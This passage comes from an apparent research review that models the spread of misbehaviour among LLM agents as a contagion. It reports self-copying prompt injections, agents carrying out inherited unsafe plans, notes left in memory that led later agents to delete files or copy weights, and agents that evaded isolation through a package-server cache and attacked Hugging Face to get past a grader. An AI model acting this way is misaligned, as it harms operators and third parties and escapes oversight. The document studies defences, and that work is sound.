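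If this only lowered the average success rate, it would make little difference. A drop from 96% to 74% would cut a reproduction number of 21 by 23%, to about 16. Weakening that accumulates with each rewording could matter much more. Suppose the first affected agent turns three others, but each rewording makes the payload 20% less effective. Agents in the next four generations turn 2.4, 1.92, 1.54 and 1.23 others each, and after the fifth handover each agent turns only 0.98. New cases peak at about 26 per generation, and the outbreak then fades, although its initial reproduction number was 3.

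That protection would disappear if the original text remained available, since an agent that found it would restart the chain at full strength. Rewording also creates variation between copies, and the versions that survive best are the ones that spread. A payload could therefore become more robust over many handovers, but chains of five are too short to show whether this happens.

Rewording may also change how repeated exposures combine. An agent that receives three differently worded versions of a message may take them for independent advice from three colleagues, which is a better reason to act than three identical copies that look like one message forwarded three times. So even if rewording makes each copy of a payload less effective, several versions arriving together might recover some of the lost effect, but no agent in these experiments received more than one version.

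### One inherited plan

In RogueHandoff-20, the 20 scenarios that Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab released in September 2026, agents carried out 40–95% of the unsafe plans they inherited. To help isolate the effect of inheritance, another condition had a user ask the agent outright for the same prohibited action. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 40% of these direct requests but carried out 85% of the inherited plans. The corresponding rates were 20% and 55% for GLM-5.3, and 10% and 40% for its smaller Flash version. Qwen3.8-27B complied with 90% of direct requests, so its 95% rate with inherited plans shows little about inheritance. Each figure comes from one run of 20 scenarios, and the differences between conditions for Qwen and GLM-5.3 Flash could be due to chance.

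All four rates are above 25%, so the argument against reinforcement in threads of three applies here too. But the exposure was unusually strong. A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote the plans, which were then placed in the recipient's own history with an instruction to continue. A colleague's remark in a team chat would have much less influence. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, a single admission of cheating by a scripted peer raised the average cheating rate by only about three percentage points. Weak exposures like this leave the most room for reinforcement.

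Wu and colleagues also cut some of the plans short. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 5%, 20% and 5% of scenarios when it received roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the plan, compared with 40% when it received the whole plan. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm with any of the partial plans, but did in 85% of scenarios with the whole plan. GLM caused harm only when the fragment contained a complete action, such as a fully specified command. Six of the 22 fragments with a complete action led to harm, and none of the 38 that broke off in the middle of reasoning or text did. DeepSeek's zeros are less informative, because with partial plans it never completed the task safely either, but ran out of time or left the task unresolved.

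This jump from almost no effect to a large one resembles the response that produces hysteresis, but it occurred within one exposure, as the agent received more of a single plan. It would count as reinforcement only if different affected agents supplied the missing parts, for example one the justification and another the command.

### What the RogueHandoff model assumes

Wu and colleagues' reproduction number for identical agents is

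R₀ = dq,

where d is the average number of handovers and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the plan. With q between 40% and 95%, an outbreak can grow if an affected agent makes more than 2.5 or 1.05 handovers, respectively, before it recovers. These thresholds treat the measured harm as the adoption probability, although an agent could adopt a plan and pass it on without carrying it out.

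For populations that mix different models, a table replaces the single number. Each entry is the average number of agents of one type that an affected agent of another type converts. R₀ is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which cases eventually multiply from one generation to the next. The table can account for models that resist well and models that hand over often, but it still adds up separate handovers, so it cannot represent a recipient that inherits two unsafe plans at once.

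The scenarios stop after one handover, so they do not test how cases multiply. They also leave it very uncertain how often misbehaviour arises naturally, because a model that causes no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate as high as 13.9%.

### OpenAI's self-copying injections

OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its own models could be made to copy prompt injections. It had found these injections in June with GPT-Red, an automated system that searches for ways to attack its models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes examples involving email, files and Slack, each showing one agent reproducing the injection. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. The vulnerable models were research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in the Slack example, GPT-5.5.

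These cases confirm that one exposure can be enough, but the published accounts give no success rates from which to estimate q. GPT-Red's search also selected for injections that work in a single encounter. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it rewarded GPT-Red for injections that made a model repeat them in a public output. This search would not have found an injection that needed three agents to deliver it.

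The same selection affects most attack research, and it will affect real attackers, who have good reason to prefer a payload that works on first contact. The evidence that copied injections are simple contagions therefore applies well to deliberate attacks, but less well to misbehaviour that agents invent and pass on by accident, which nobody has optimised to spread.

Outbreaks may still occur among better-defended models if enough agents read each message. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, combined published injection rates with the number of agents that read a shared channel. With ten readers, one compromised agent could start an outbreak even among agents running the most resistant frontier model in LivePI, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. If an affected agent posts once before it recovers, an outbreak with ten readers requires an adoption rate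 above 10%. More readers raise the reproduction number but do not turn a simple contagion into a complex one.

### When better resistance brings hysteresis back

Defences lower q₁, which leaves more room for a second affected agent to raise the success rate. OpenAI now trains its models against self-copying injections, and in July 2026 it reported a sixfold reduction in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest benchmark of direct injections. If the agents in the worm experiment improved by the same factor, their success rates would fall from 40–84% to 7–14%. Two affected agents together would then satisfy q₂ > 4q₁ if they succeeded more than 27–56% of the time. Whether they would depends on what the agents they target learned in training. Agents that learned to distrust instructions from any peer would resist two almost as well as one, but those that learned to distrust unusual requests might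 comply once the request no longer seemed unusual.

A rule that agents should act only on confirmed information could have the same result. Wang and Saxena recommend checking sources against one another before trading. Their results support this, since all three language models they tested sold an entire position after one fake headline. But if the second source is another agent, it may be affected too. A clean agent would then ignore one affected agent but believe two, so the contagion could not start from a single case. Requiring confirmation from a source that the agents cannot write to would avoid this.

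Suppose that a clean agent has a 5% chance of becoming affected when one partner in a thread is affected, and a 40% chance when two are. If the two exposures acted independently, the second figure would be just under 10%. In threads of three, an outbreak could start from a few affected agents once each agent joined more than ten threads per recovery time, and prevalence would jump to 67%. To end the outbreak, an operator would have to reduce the rate to below 7.5 threads per recovery time. With independent exposures, the outbreak would start and end at the same rate of ten.

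To test whether adoption depends on repeated exposure, researchers could give clean agents the same payload or plan from one, two or three different affected agents and record how many adopt it. Another group would receive it two or three times from a single agent, to separate the effect of more sources from the effect of more messages. If each exposure acts independently and one succeeds 20% of the time, two should succeed 36% of the time and three 49%. A faster rise than this shows reinforcement, and a curve that starts near zero and climbs steeply at the second or third source would make hysteresis possible again. With about 200 agents in each group, the experiment could tell a rise from 5% to 40% apart from one too small to matter.

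Even if one exposure is enough for an agent to adopt the misbehaviour, hysteresis could arise if affected agents recover more slowly among other affected agents. An agent that has inherited an unsafe plan might abandon it when an unaffected peer objects, but keep following it when all its peers are too. The restarts in the worm experiment left each agent alone with its stored instruction, so they do not test this. To test it, a researcher would have to place affected agents among different numbers of affected peers and record how long each takes to stop.

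## How do contact networks and differences between agents alter the prediction?

Hysteresis is most likely when agents are alike and any two are only a few contacts apart. When agents interact only with near neighbours, one state, clean or affected, usually spreads and replaces the other, so the outcome no longer depends on the past. Differences between agents can remove the jump between these states, or turn it into a jump from a mild outbreak to a severe one. Among common deployments, a message board used by many copies of one model is closest to the fully connected case, and a one-way pipeline is furthest from it.

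### Two contagions on random networks and on a grid

Networks can be compared using the symbiotic contact process, in which two behaviours spread through single contacts and slow each other's recovery. In *The symbiotic contact process*, Sampaio Filho, dos Santos and colleagues (2018) simulated a version in which an individual with both behaviours loses each at a quarter of the normal rate. In the equations for a fully connected population, neither behaviour can take hold from a small start until the transmission rate reaches 1, where each jumps to half the population. Once established, both last until the rate falls below 2√(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.866, where each still affects 21%.

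Simulations of 50,000 individuals reproduced this loop, both when everyone could meet everyone and when each individual had its own randomly chosen contacts. In runs with the same transmission rate but different starting prevalence, populations that started low became clean, while those that started high stayed affected.

Sampaio Filho and colleagues conclude that the transition is continuous on a square grid, where individuals meet only their four nearest neighbours. On a grid of 200 by 200 sites, raising and lowering the transmission rate still produced a loop, but the loop narrowed when they doubled the waiting time at each step. At a rate of 1.15, just above the grid's onset threshold of 1.137, every starting prevalence led to the same affected state. Comparing only two waiting times would be weak evidence on its own, but the test with different starting levels supports the same conclusion.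 The researchers conjecture that the jump appears only in grids of more than four dimensions, which in this respect behave like a fully connected population.

### Fronts between clean and affected regions

In a fully connected population, all agents face the same prevalence of misbehaviour. On a grid, one region can be clean while another is heavily affected, and the two meet along a front. If the front moves into the clean region, a large enough affected patch eventually takes over the whole grid, and if it moves into the affected region, a large enough clean patch does the same.

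For this reason, a very large system of this kind is bistable only at the exact transition point, as Villa Martín, Bonachela and Muñoz (2014) note in *Quenched disorder forbids discontinuous transitions in non-equilibrium low-dimensional systems*. They simulated a grid on which a contagion needs pairs of affected individuals to spread. The average lifetime of an outbreak at first grew exponentially with grid size, as it does in a fully connected population, but beyond a critical size it fell, because a larger grid has more places where a clean patch can start.

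The reinforcement model shows how much of the bistable range disappears. Suppose agents work in a long row of large teams, mix freely within their team and sometimes move to a neighbouring one. Prevalence then also depends on the position x along the row:

∂ρ/∂t = f(ρ) + D ∂²ρ/∂x², with f(ρ) = −ρ + βρ(1 − ρ) + γρ²(1 − ρ).

Here D measures how quickly agents move. When a front stands still, the right-hand side is zero everywhere. Multiplying it by the slope ∂ρ/∂x and adding up along the row makes the movement term vanish, because prevalence is flat on both sides far from the front. What remains is the condition that the integral of f from zero to the prevalence of an established outbreak equals zero, which gives

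9γ(1 − β) = 2(γ − β)².

For γ = 2.25, the solution is β ≈ 0.79. In a fully connected population, both states are stable for β between 0.75 and 1. In the row of teams, affected regions expand when β is above 0.79, and clean regions expand when it is below.

At β = 0.77, an operator ending an outbreak in a fully connected population has to reset 38% of the affected agents at once. In the row, resetting one sufficiently long stretch of teams is enough, and the clean region then spreads by itself. At β = 0.9, however, staying below the tipping prevalence of 9% no longer protects the population in the row, because an established outbreak in a few neighbouring teams can spread to all the others, even if those few teams contain less than 1% of the agents. If agents move between teams only very rarely, a front can get stuck, and each team then keeps its own state.

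Moving fronts explain why the loop disappears, but prevalence could still jump where the front changes direction. In some contagions, including the symbiotic contact process, local chance fluctuations on a grid smooth out the jump as well. The earlier grid experiment with language-model agents could not show either effect because those agents mostly ignored their neighbours.

### Contagions that cannot cross a straight edge

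Some contagions keep a bistable range even on a grid, because their fronts cannot advance into unaffected areas. The contagion studied by Lorenzoni and colleagues, for example, needs two affected neighbours out of four to spread, so an affected block can't grow past a straight edge or regain a row it has lost, however high the transmission rate is.

On a grid of a million sites, an outbreak that began with every site affected survived at transmission rates above 4.9, more than twice the threshold of 2.12 for a fully connected network. Above that rate, the result depended on the starting prevalence. Lorenzoni and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, on a square grid, a sparse enough outbreak of this type dies out at any transmission rate.

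Such an outbreak can take extremely long to disappear. It breaks up into isolated clusters, and the largest last by far the longest. When 10% of the sites were affected at the start and the transmission rate was 7.15, the elapsed time about doubled with each halving of prevalence. At a rate of 9, prevalence fell in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time, so each halving multiplied the elapsed time by 16. An operator could easily mistake these slowly dying clusters for a stable outbreak.

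At rates above 8, the paper's theory predicts that the decline would eventually reverse on an infinitely large grid. Such a grid would contain a huge cluster somewhere, which could grow by merging with small clusters along its edge before they vanished. The reversal would occur only on an extremely large grid.

### Random networks and hubs

The slow decline did not occur when Lorenzoni and colleagues gave each of 250,000 individuals six randomly chosen contacts, whatever the starting prevalence or transmission rate. Random links create shortcuts between distant parts of the network, so affected individuals do not stay in separate clusters.

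The jump remained, but at a higher transmission rate and prevalence than the fully connected equation predicts. An established outbreak collapsed when the transmission rate fell below 2.33, at a prevalence of 41%, whereas the equation for six contacts gives 1.72 and 30%. Varghese and Durrett found a similar difference in the quadratic contact process on a random network of 100,000 individuals with four contacts on average. At transmission rates between 0.9 and 2.3, the outbreak survived if everyone was affected at the start but died out if only a tenth were. Their fully connected calculation gives a lower limit of 0.5 rather than 0.9. On networks with few contacts, the fully connected equations therefore predict hysteresis correctly but overestimate how far transmission must fall to end an established outbreak.

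Hubs, meaning individuals with far more contacts than most, change the result more fundamentally. If a contagion needs two affected contacts, an individual's risk depends on how many pairs of contacts it has. Someone with 10 contacts has 45 pairs, while someone with 1,000 has 499,500. Varghese and Durrett considered networks in which the share of individuals with k contacts falls as a power of k. When the exponent is between 2 and 3, the average number of pairs grows without limit as the network grows, and the persistence threshold shrinks to zero. Prevalence then rises continuously from zero, so there is no hysteresis, but any transmission at all can sustain an outbreak. With an exponent above 3, very large hubs are rarer and the calculation again gives a jump.

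An AI agent can hardly be a hub of this kind in a single step, because its context limits how many messages it can read. It could become one over time, for example as an orchestrator that reads reports from thousands of workers and keeps the reports in its context.

### Fixed differences on a grid

Agents may differ permanently in how easily they adopt a behaviour or how quickly they recover, which physicists call *quenched disorder*. Villa Martín and colleagues added such differences to their grid by giving each site its own recovery probability, drawn at random between zero and twice the average. The final state near the transition had depended on the starting prevalence, but with these differences, starting levels from 0.006% to 100% all led to the same low prevalence, and the transition became continuous.

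The explanation comes from the theory of magnets. Chance makes some regions of the grid more favourable to the contagion than others. In a region of L by L sites, the random differences add up to a net advantage proportional to L, the square root of the number of sites. The length of the region's boundary is also proportional to L. More detailed calculations show that the random advantage outweighs the effect of the boundary in this borderline case, so affected islands form inside clean regions and vice versa, and neither state can fill the grid. In three dimensions, the boundary grows as L² while the advantage grows only as L to the power 1.5, so the argument no longer rules out a jump. It also does not rule one out on random networks, where a group of agents cannot easily be separated from the rest.

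Neto and Brigatti (2019), in *Discontinuous transitions can survive to quenched disorder in a two-dimensional nonequilibrium system*, found a counterexample to Villa Martín and colleagues' conjecture that fixed differences always remove jumps in two-dimensional systems with an absorbing state. In their model, the naming game, agents on a grid talk in pairs and try to agree on a word. If the listener already knows the speaker's word, both forget all their other words with a certain probability. The whole grid settles on one word when this probability is above about one third, and several words coexist when it is lower. Neto and Brigatti gave each agent its own probability, up to 0.2 above or below the average. This moved the transition slightly, from 0.329 to about 0.342, but it remained abrupt.

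Neto and Brigatti suggest that the number of absorbing states explains the difference. Once a region of their grid has settled on a word, no agent inside it starts using another, so islands cannot form. In a contagion, individuals can recover anywhere in an affected region, so uninfected islands can form there. Misbehaving AI agents are closer to the contagion if they sometimes correct themselves. The opinion experiments are also closer to it, because each agent had a small chance of giving the other answer even in a unanimous group.

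### Mixed agents in a connected population

In a fully connected population, the effect of differences depends on which agents are added. Some agents may never adopt the behaviour, like the two Claude models that never cheated in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues. Suppose a fraction s of the agents can adopt it, and let y be the prevalence among them. Reinforcement then gives

dy/dt = −y + (1 − y)(sβy + s²γy²).

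Resistant agents therefore act like a filter that inspects messages one at a time, multiplying β by s and γ by s². The transition is discontinuous only if s²γ is above 1. With γ = 2.25, replacing a third of the population with resistant agents removes hysteresis.

A few agents that always misbehave have the opposite effect. At β = 0.8 and γ = 2.25, a clean population is stable if it contains no such agents. Once they make up about 0.8% of the population, the low-prevalence state disappears and prevalence climbs to 47%. Removing these agents afterwards lowers prevalence only to 44%. A single badly configured model could therefore push a large mixed population into widespread misbehaviour even if it runs only 80 of 10,000 agents.

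Agents may also differ in how many affected contacts it takes to affect them. In *Double transitions and hysteresis in heterogeneous contagion processes*, Kook, Choi and Min (2021) simulated random networks of 10,000 individuals with an average of ten contacts each. Some individuals adopted a behaviour after one contact with an adopter, and the others only after five contacts in the same time step. Everyone dropped the behaviour after each step unless their contacts triggered it again.

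If fewer than about two thirds of individuals needed five contacts to adopt the behaviour, prevalence rose without a jump. Above that share, there were two transitions. When 80% needed five contacts, for example, the behaviour began to spread once the chance of contact along each link passed one third, but gradually and mainly among those who needed only one contact. At a much higher chance of contact, those who needed five adopted it all at once.

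Only the jump showed hysteresis. When the chance of contact was about 0.8, both a low and a high prevalence were stable. Lowering the chance of contact could end the severe outbreak but leave the mild one, which continued until the chance fell below one third. Individuals in the most densely connected part of the network kept the severe outbreak going, so they are the obvious ones to reset first. The gradual rise and the jump also appeared when the stubborn individuals adopted the behaviour once half of their contacts, rather than a fixed number, had done so.

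Because of this pattern, a developer testing for hysteresis might lower β, see prevalence respond smoothly while the outbreak is mild, and conclude too soon that there is none. The smoother changes that Okawa found in mixed groups of debating agents do not rule out hysteresis either, because those groups had at most ten members.

### Pipelines, hubs and message boards

Real multi-agent systems often have a planned layout. In a pipeline, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hub-and-spoke system, a manager gives tasks to workers and collects their results. In a mesh, or on a message board, everyone can read everyone else's posts. The largest eigenvalue of the table of contacts shows how quickly cases would multiply if each contact turned exactly one agent:

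| Layout of ten agents | Largest eigenvalue | Which clean agents can hear from two affected agents? |
|---|---|---|
| One-way pipeline | 0 | none |
| Manager with nine workers | 3 | only the manager |
| Mesh or message board | 9 | all |

The value for a pipeline is zero because nothing travels back to earlier agents. Once the first agent recovers, no other agent can make it misbehave again, and the same then holds for the second agent and each one after it. An outbreak in a strict pipeline therefore cannot sustain itself if agents recover. A reviewer that sends work back creates a loop, which makes a lasting outbreak possible.

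With a manager and m workers, the eigenvalue is √m, because misbehaviour can spread between workers only through the manager. Each worker hears only from the manager, so reinforcement can occur only when the manager hears from several affected workers. Resetting the manager alone may not help if the workers can make it misbehave again.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues compared these layouts in six popular software frameworks (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026). They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In pipelines the error spread step by step. In hub-and-spoke systems it spread suddenly once the manager adopted it, and in meshes it reached nearly all agents within three message steps. In five of the six frameworks every agent adopted the error, including in systems with a reviewer.

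Where an error started made a large difference in the two hub-and-spoke frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. An error planted in the manager reached all agents in both frameworks, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This suggests that the managers often ignored or corrected a single faulty report. The experiment did not test whether managers are more likely to accept an error when several workers report the same one.

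These results concern how errors spread and do not test for hysteresis. Xie and colleagues fitted a model in which each exposure has an independent chance of passing on the error, so repeated exposures do not reinforce each other. The fitted recovery rate was between zero and 2.5% per round, so errors would have persisted for the length of the experiment in any layout. They also report "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction. But their measure counts the erroneous material that accumulated before the correction, which would increase with delay even if a late correction worked as well as an early one.

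Ten agents are too few for long-lasting hysteresis in the reinforcement model. The message board used by about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents is a better candidate for it. According to *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026), most of these agents were interchangeable. They were short-lived copies of a few models, had tasks from a common pool and read the same posts. This is about as close as a real deployment has come to a uniform, fully connected population.

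The match was still imperfect. One agent sent an estimated 10% of all task assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Also, copies of a model share its tendencies but can respond differently to the same post if their instructions or histories differ. A board that shows each reader only the newest or most popular posts would be even further from full connection, because a few posts would have most of the influence.

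### Outbreaks that block recovery

The networks discussed so far stay the same during an outbreak. If an outbreak damages the connections through which agents recover, a local network can create hysteresis instead of removing it. Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues (2016) modelled this in *Connectivity disruption sparks explosive epidemic spreading* as a simple contagion on a network where one central node supplies the means of recovery. An affected individual can recover only if a path of clean individuals connects it to the centre. A clean individual becomes affected at once if affected ones cut it off from the centre.

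Just above the ordinary onset threshold, an outbreak on a square grid grew slowly until it surrounded the centre, then took over most of the remaining population in a single jump. Higher transmission rates produced more jumps, but smaller ones. The paper proves that such a population always ends either completely clean or completely affected. A sweep on a 128-by-128 grid showed hysteresis at three waiting times.

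The hysteresis disappeared when the researchers gave about half of the individuals an extra link to a randomly chosen individual, possibly a distant one. It was also absent from a friendship network of 2,539 school pupils. It remained in one artificial network with long-range links, so such links do not always remove it. If the centre has a direct link to everyone, affected individuals can always recover and the model becomes the SIS model again.

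A similar problem could arise if a monitoring agent sends its corrections through other agents. If misbehaving agents fail to forward the corrections, agents that can be reached only through them would not recover. Losing contact with a monitor would not normally make a well-behaved agent misbehave, so the sudden jumps in the model are probably exaggerated. The loss of recovery is more realistic, and a separate channel from the monitor to each agent prevents it.

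### Agents that choose by payoff

Contagion models assume that contact changes an agent's behaviour with some probability. An agent may instead decide by weighing what it would gain, in which case other agents influence it by changing its payoff. A *mean-field game* models a large population of such agents. Each agent makes the best choice given the population's overall behaviour, and that behaviour must match the combined choices of all the agents.

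Graber used such a game to model the July 2026 incident, in which 684 of the agents on OpenAI's message board attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but many believed that the grader would check how they had obtained them. They hoped that the attack would help them get past this check. In the model, attacking is worthwhile at a given moment if

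π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η.

Here π is the probability an agent assigns to the grader checking, and ψ is the rate at which a single attacker can fix its own record. The term εaM is the value an agent places on helping the M agents on the board, and η is the perceived risk of being caught. If agents don't care about helping others, ε is zero, and with ψ = 1 and η = 0.5 they attack only if they think the probability that the grader checks is above one third.

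In this basic model, more attackers make attacking less attractive, because someone is more likely to soon find a method that works for everybody, which is a reason to wait. To look for a second stable outcome, Graber solved the model twice for each of 4,236 sets of parameters, first assuming that nobody attacks and then that everyone does. Both starting points led to the same result for every set.

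A second outcome appeared when attackers could discover a technique that made further attacks more effective. More attackers would discover it sooner, which strengthened the reason to attack. In one example with π = 0.4, nobody attacked if the calculation started from no attack, but 70% did if it started from a widespread one. On data from the real message board, the two starting points gave different results for 9% of the parameter sets. Graber concludes that an attack can continue even when agents' beliefs are too weak to have started it, so a measure that changes those beliefs has to come before the attack.

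This resembles hysteresis, but the second outcome exists because agents expect a widespread attack and act accordingly, whereas hysteresis depends on what has already happened. Agents in the model never stop attacking, so the model cannot show whether a population would recover. Wherever this version seemed to match the real incident best, the match disappeared when Graber repeated the calculation with shorter time steps.

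The best explanation of which agents joined the attack, and when, needed no influence between agents. The share of agents on the board that were attacking stayed near 22% for 32 hours, then rose to 92% within about 13 hours. Graber reproduced most of this rise with agents that differed in their beliefs and reacted separately to six public discoveries, although the rise resembles the second transition in the simulations by Kook and colleagues. Each discovery made attacking worthwhile for agents with weaker beliefs. The model reached only 83% at the end. It also took the times of the discoveries from the record, so it explains how agents responded to the discoveries but not how a few agents coordinated to make them.

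If agents choose by payoff, an operator can also change what an attack achieves by preventing agents from altering the record of how they got their answers. In the basic model, attacking is then never worthwhile, provided that agents see some risk in attacking and are not completely certain that the grader checks. This holds however many agents are already attacking, so the measure stops new ones from joining even if the operator introduces it late.

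## Can misbehaviour return from memory, files and public pages after agents are reset?

Misbehaviour can return after a complete reset if affected agents have left unsafe text where later agents will read it. This requires neither reinforcement nor a second stable state, so it can happen in a population without hysteresis. In experiments, agents have carried out goals that earlier agents left in memory or files, but these tests covered only one handover. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents kept using shared message boards after humans had deleted earlier messages, though in one incident the new board did not develop from the old one.

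### A model with a written store

A *written store* consists of memory, files, shared pages or configuration that outlast a session and that later agents read. Let w be the amount of unsafe text in the store. The simple model then becomes

dρ/dt = (βρ + κw)(1 − ρ) − ρ

dw/dt = αρ − δw.

Affected agents add text to the store at rate α, and text disappears at rate δ, for example because someone deletes it. The rate κ measures how readily clean agents become affected by reading the store. Epidemiologists use equations like these for diseases such as cholera, in which infected people contaminate water that others drink. The values below illustrate the mechanism and do not come from measurements of AI agents.

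An affected agent can now turn others in two ways. It stays affected for one unit of time on average and turns β agents through direct contact. During that time it also writes α units of text, each of which lasts for a time 1/δ on average and turns κ agents per unit of time. The reproduction number is therefore

β + κα/δ.

Suppose that β = 0.5, κα = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. Each affected agent leads 0.5 other agents on average to misbehave through direct contact, so an outbreak that spread only this way would die out. The text the agent leaves behind leads one more to misbehave on average, because the text lasts ten times as long as the agent stays affected. The reproduction number is therefore 1.5, and the outbreak sustains itself.

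The store settles at w = αρ/δ. Substituting this into the first equation gives the SIS model again, with 1.5 in place of β, so a third of the agents are affected in the long run. The population reaches this level from any start except a clean population with an empty store. Long-run prevalence rises from zero without a jump as the reproduction number passes 1, and there is no bistable range.

### Relapse after a reset

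Suppose an operator resets every agent at once but doesn't clear the store. Prevalence drops from 33% to zero, but the clean agents immediately start reading the old text. If agents take ten minutes to recover on average, 21% are affected again after ten minutes and 28% after 20. The original outbreak doubled only about every hour and a half, because the first affected agents had to fill the store. An operator who compared the two outbreaks might wrongly conclude that the agents had become more susceptible.

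Emptying the store without resetting the agents also fails. Prevalence falls to about 9% while the affected agents write new text, then climbs back to 33%. A lasting clean-up therefore has to cover both the agents and the store. To stop the next case from starting a new outbreak, the operator also has to bring the reproduction number below 1. In this example, blocking all direct contact would reduce it only to 1. Deleting text after less than 50 minutes on average, instead of 100, would bring it below 1 even with no change in direct contact.

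A store can slow an outbreak's decline so much that the outbreak looks stable. With κα = 0.04 and the other values unchanged, the reproduction number is 0.9, so the outbreak dies out. Once few agents are affected, prevalence halves about every seven hours. Without a store but with the same reproduction number, it would halve in just over an hour.

Unsafe text that nobody ever deletes can cause harm without contagion, because new agents keep becoming affected by reading it, even if none of them writes anything or influences another agent. The term κw then stays constant and acts like the rate of spontaneous origination h. The worm on OpenClaw survived restarts in a similar way.

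The store could produce hysteresis if agents had to read text from two different authors before they became affected. The term κw would become κw², and substituting w = αρ/δ would turn it into the reinforcement term γρ², where γ = κ(α/δ)². The model would then have the same long-run states as the reinforcement model. A system with a message board could therefore have hysteresis, but a relapse caused by the board is not evidence that it does.

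### Goals left for a later agent

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent could pass on a goal it could not carry out itself. They used 11 models and 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first session, a system prompt made the agent misaligned. The agent lacked a tool, permission or opportunity to act, but it could write notes to a memory that survived the session. In the second session, a new agent with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task received that memory, and the harmful action was now possible. A run counted as a success only if the first agent wrote the goal down and the second carried it out.

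In one scenario, the first agent considered a documentation folder a security risk but had permission only to read files. It left a note for later sessions. The second agent, which was asked to commit some code, had permission to delete files and deleted the folder, which was the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

When the system prompt stated the goal explicitly, 58% of runs succeeded, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these prompts also suggested carrying the goal into later sessions. In a second condition, the prompt described only what the agent valued and how it behaved, so the agent had to work out what to do and how to pass it on. The success rate fell to 18%, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages cover ten models and exclude Claude Fable 5, because its provider's safety filters blocked it in 15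 of the scenarios.

No agent took the harmful action in control runs without the misaligned prompt. The second agents therefore took it because of what they had inherited, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments with unsafe plans. The exposure was weaker than in those experiments because the second agent had its own task and received only notes.

The success rates do not show how often this would happen in practice, because Das and colleagues ran an automated search for a system prompt that produced the behaviour in each model and scenario, then replayed the best one eight times. Misalignment that arises in training, rather than from a prompt, might lead to different behaviour. However, they cite cases in which nobody had asked for the behaviour. An early version of Claude left hidden notes for future instances of itself, and OpenAI models wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries they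 use to continue long tasks.

One handover is also too short to show a sustained chain. In the model, an affected agent has to add its own text to the store, but each run here ended once the second agent had acted. The experiment therefore tests whether a note can make the agent that reads it misbehave, but does not provide a reproduction number. Even without a sustained chain, a note that nobody removes can mislead one session after another.

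### Auditing notes and removing memory

Das and colleagues tried two defences on 156 combinations of model and scenario. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 71% of them. In the first defence, Claude Opus 4.8 read each note before it entered memory and rejected those it judged adversarial, which reduced the success rate to 34%. In the second, the researchers removed the memory tools but let files persist between sessions, which reduced it to 11%.

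The auditor worked better on obviously harmful goals. Across the full set of scenarios, it cut the success rate from 48% to 14% for goals such as leaking confidential plans, but only from 68% to 40% for goals that were wrong mainly because of the context, such as softening an email that the user wanted sent word for word. The auditor saw only the note, and a note about the second kind of goal can read like an ordinary office policy.

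Without memory tools, agents wrote the goal to a file in 74% of sessions. The next agent had to find and open that file during unrelated work, which it often failed to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro left the goal in a file in all 20 scenarios, but its successor acted on it in only six. The researchers reused prompts they had optimised for memory, so prompts designed for files might have succeeded more often.

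Whether such reductions would end an outbreak depends on how much of the spread passes through the store. If auditing cut transmission through the store in the earlier example by the same proportion, the reproduction number would fall from 1.5 to 0.98. If transmission through the store were twice as high, the reproduction number would fall from 2.5 only to 1.46, and the outbreak would continue.

### After a hundred unrelated sessions

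For ten combinations of model and scenario, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight of these combinations, the later sessions added many notes of their own, and in five of those eight the goal stayed almost fully effective through all 100 sessions. The sessions could add notes but not delete any, so the original text was certain to survive. The test showed that agents continued to act on that text even when unrelated material surrounded it.

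The three failures involved the most harmful goals in this part of the study. In one case, the agent in the eleventh session wrote a warning that the memory contained a malicious instruction, and the goal stopped working. In another, the agent in the first unrelated session recorded that the instruction looked inconsistent or injected. In the third, the goal gradually lost its effect as the note was buried under about 59 kilobytes of other text. Agents can thus make a store safer by adding to it, but they must first recognise that something in it is wrong.

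Replacing the model does not reliably solve the problem. In a scenario about copying a model's weights to an outside computer, one run in eight succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the note and inherited it. Five in eight succeeded when the weaker GPT-5 Mini wrote the note and Sol inherited it. Das and colleagues found 12 such cases, in which a model was more likely to carry out another model's goal than one it had written itself. In most of them, the successor nearly always acted on a harmful note that the researchers placed directly in its memory, so it scored low on its own mainly because it rarely wrote such a note.

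### A message board that came back after a wipe

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used a shared store on a much larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents left messages in the cache of Artifactory, the server from which they downloaded software packages. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but those that found this message board posted over 70,000 messages and files. The board's raw record has 1.2 million entries, mainly because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

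Agents had used Artifactory as a message board in June. Their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced the server with a new installation. According to OpenAI, this erased every message on the old board. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of new agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit specified software vulnerabilities. The first agents in the investigators' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were communicating through Artifactory again.

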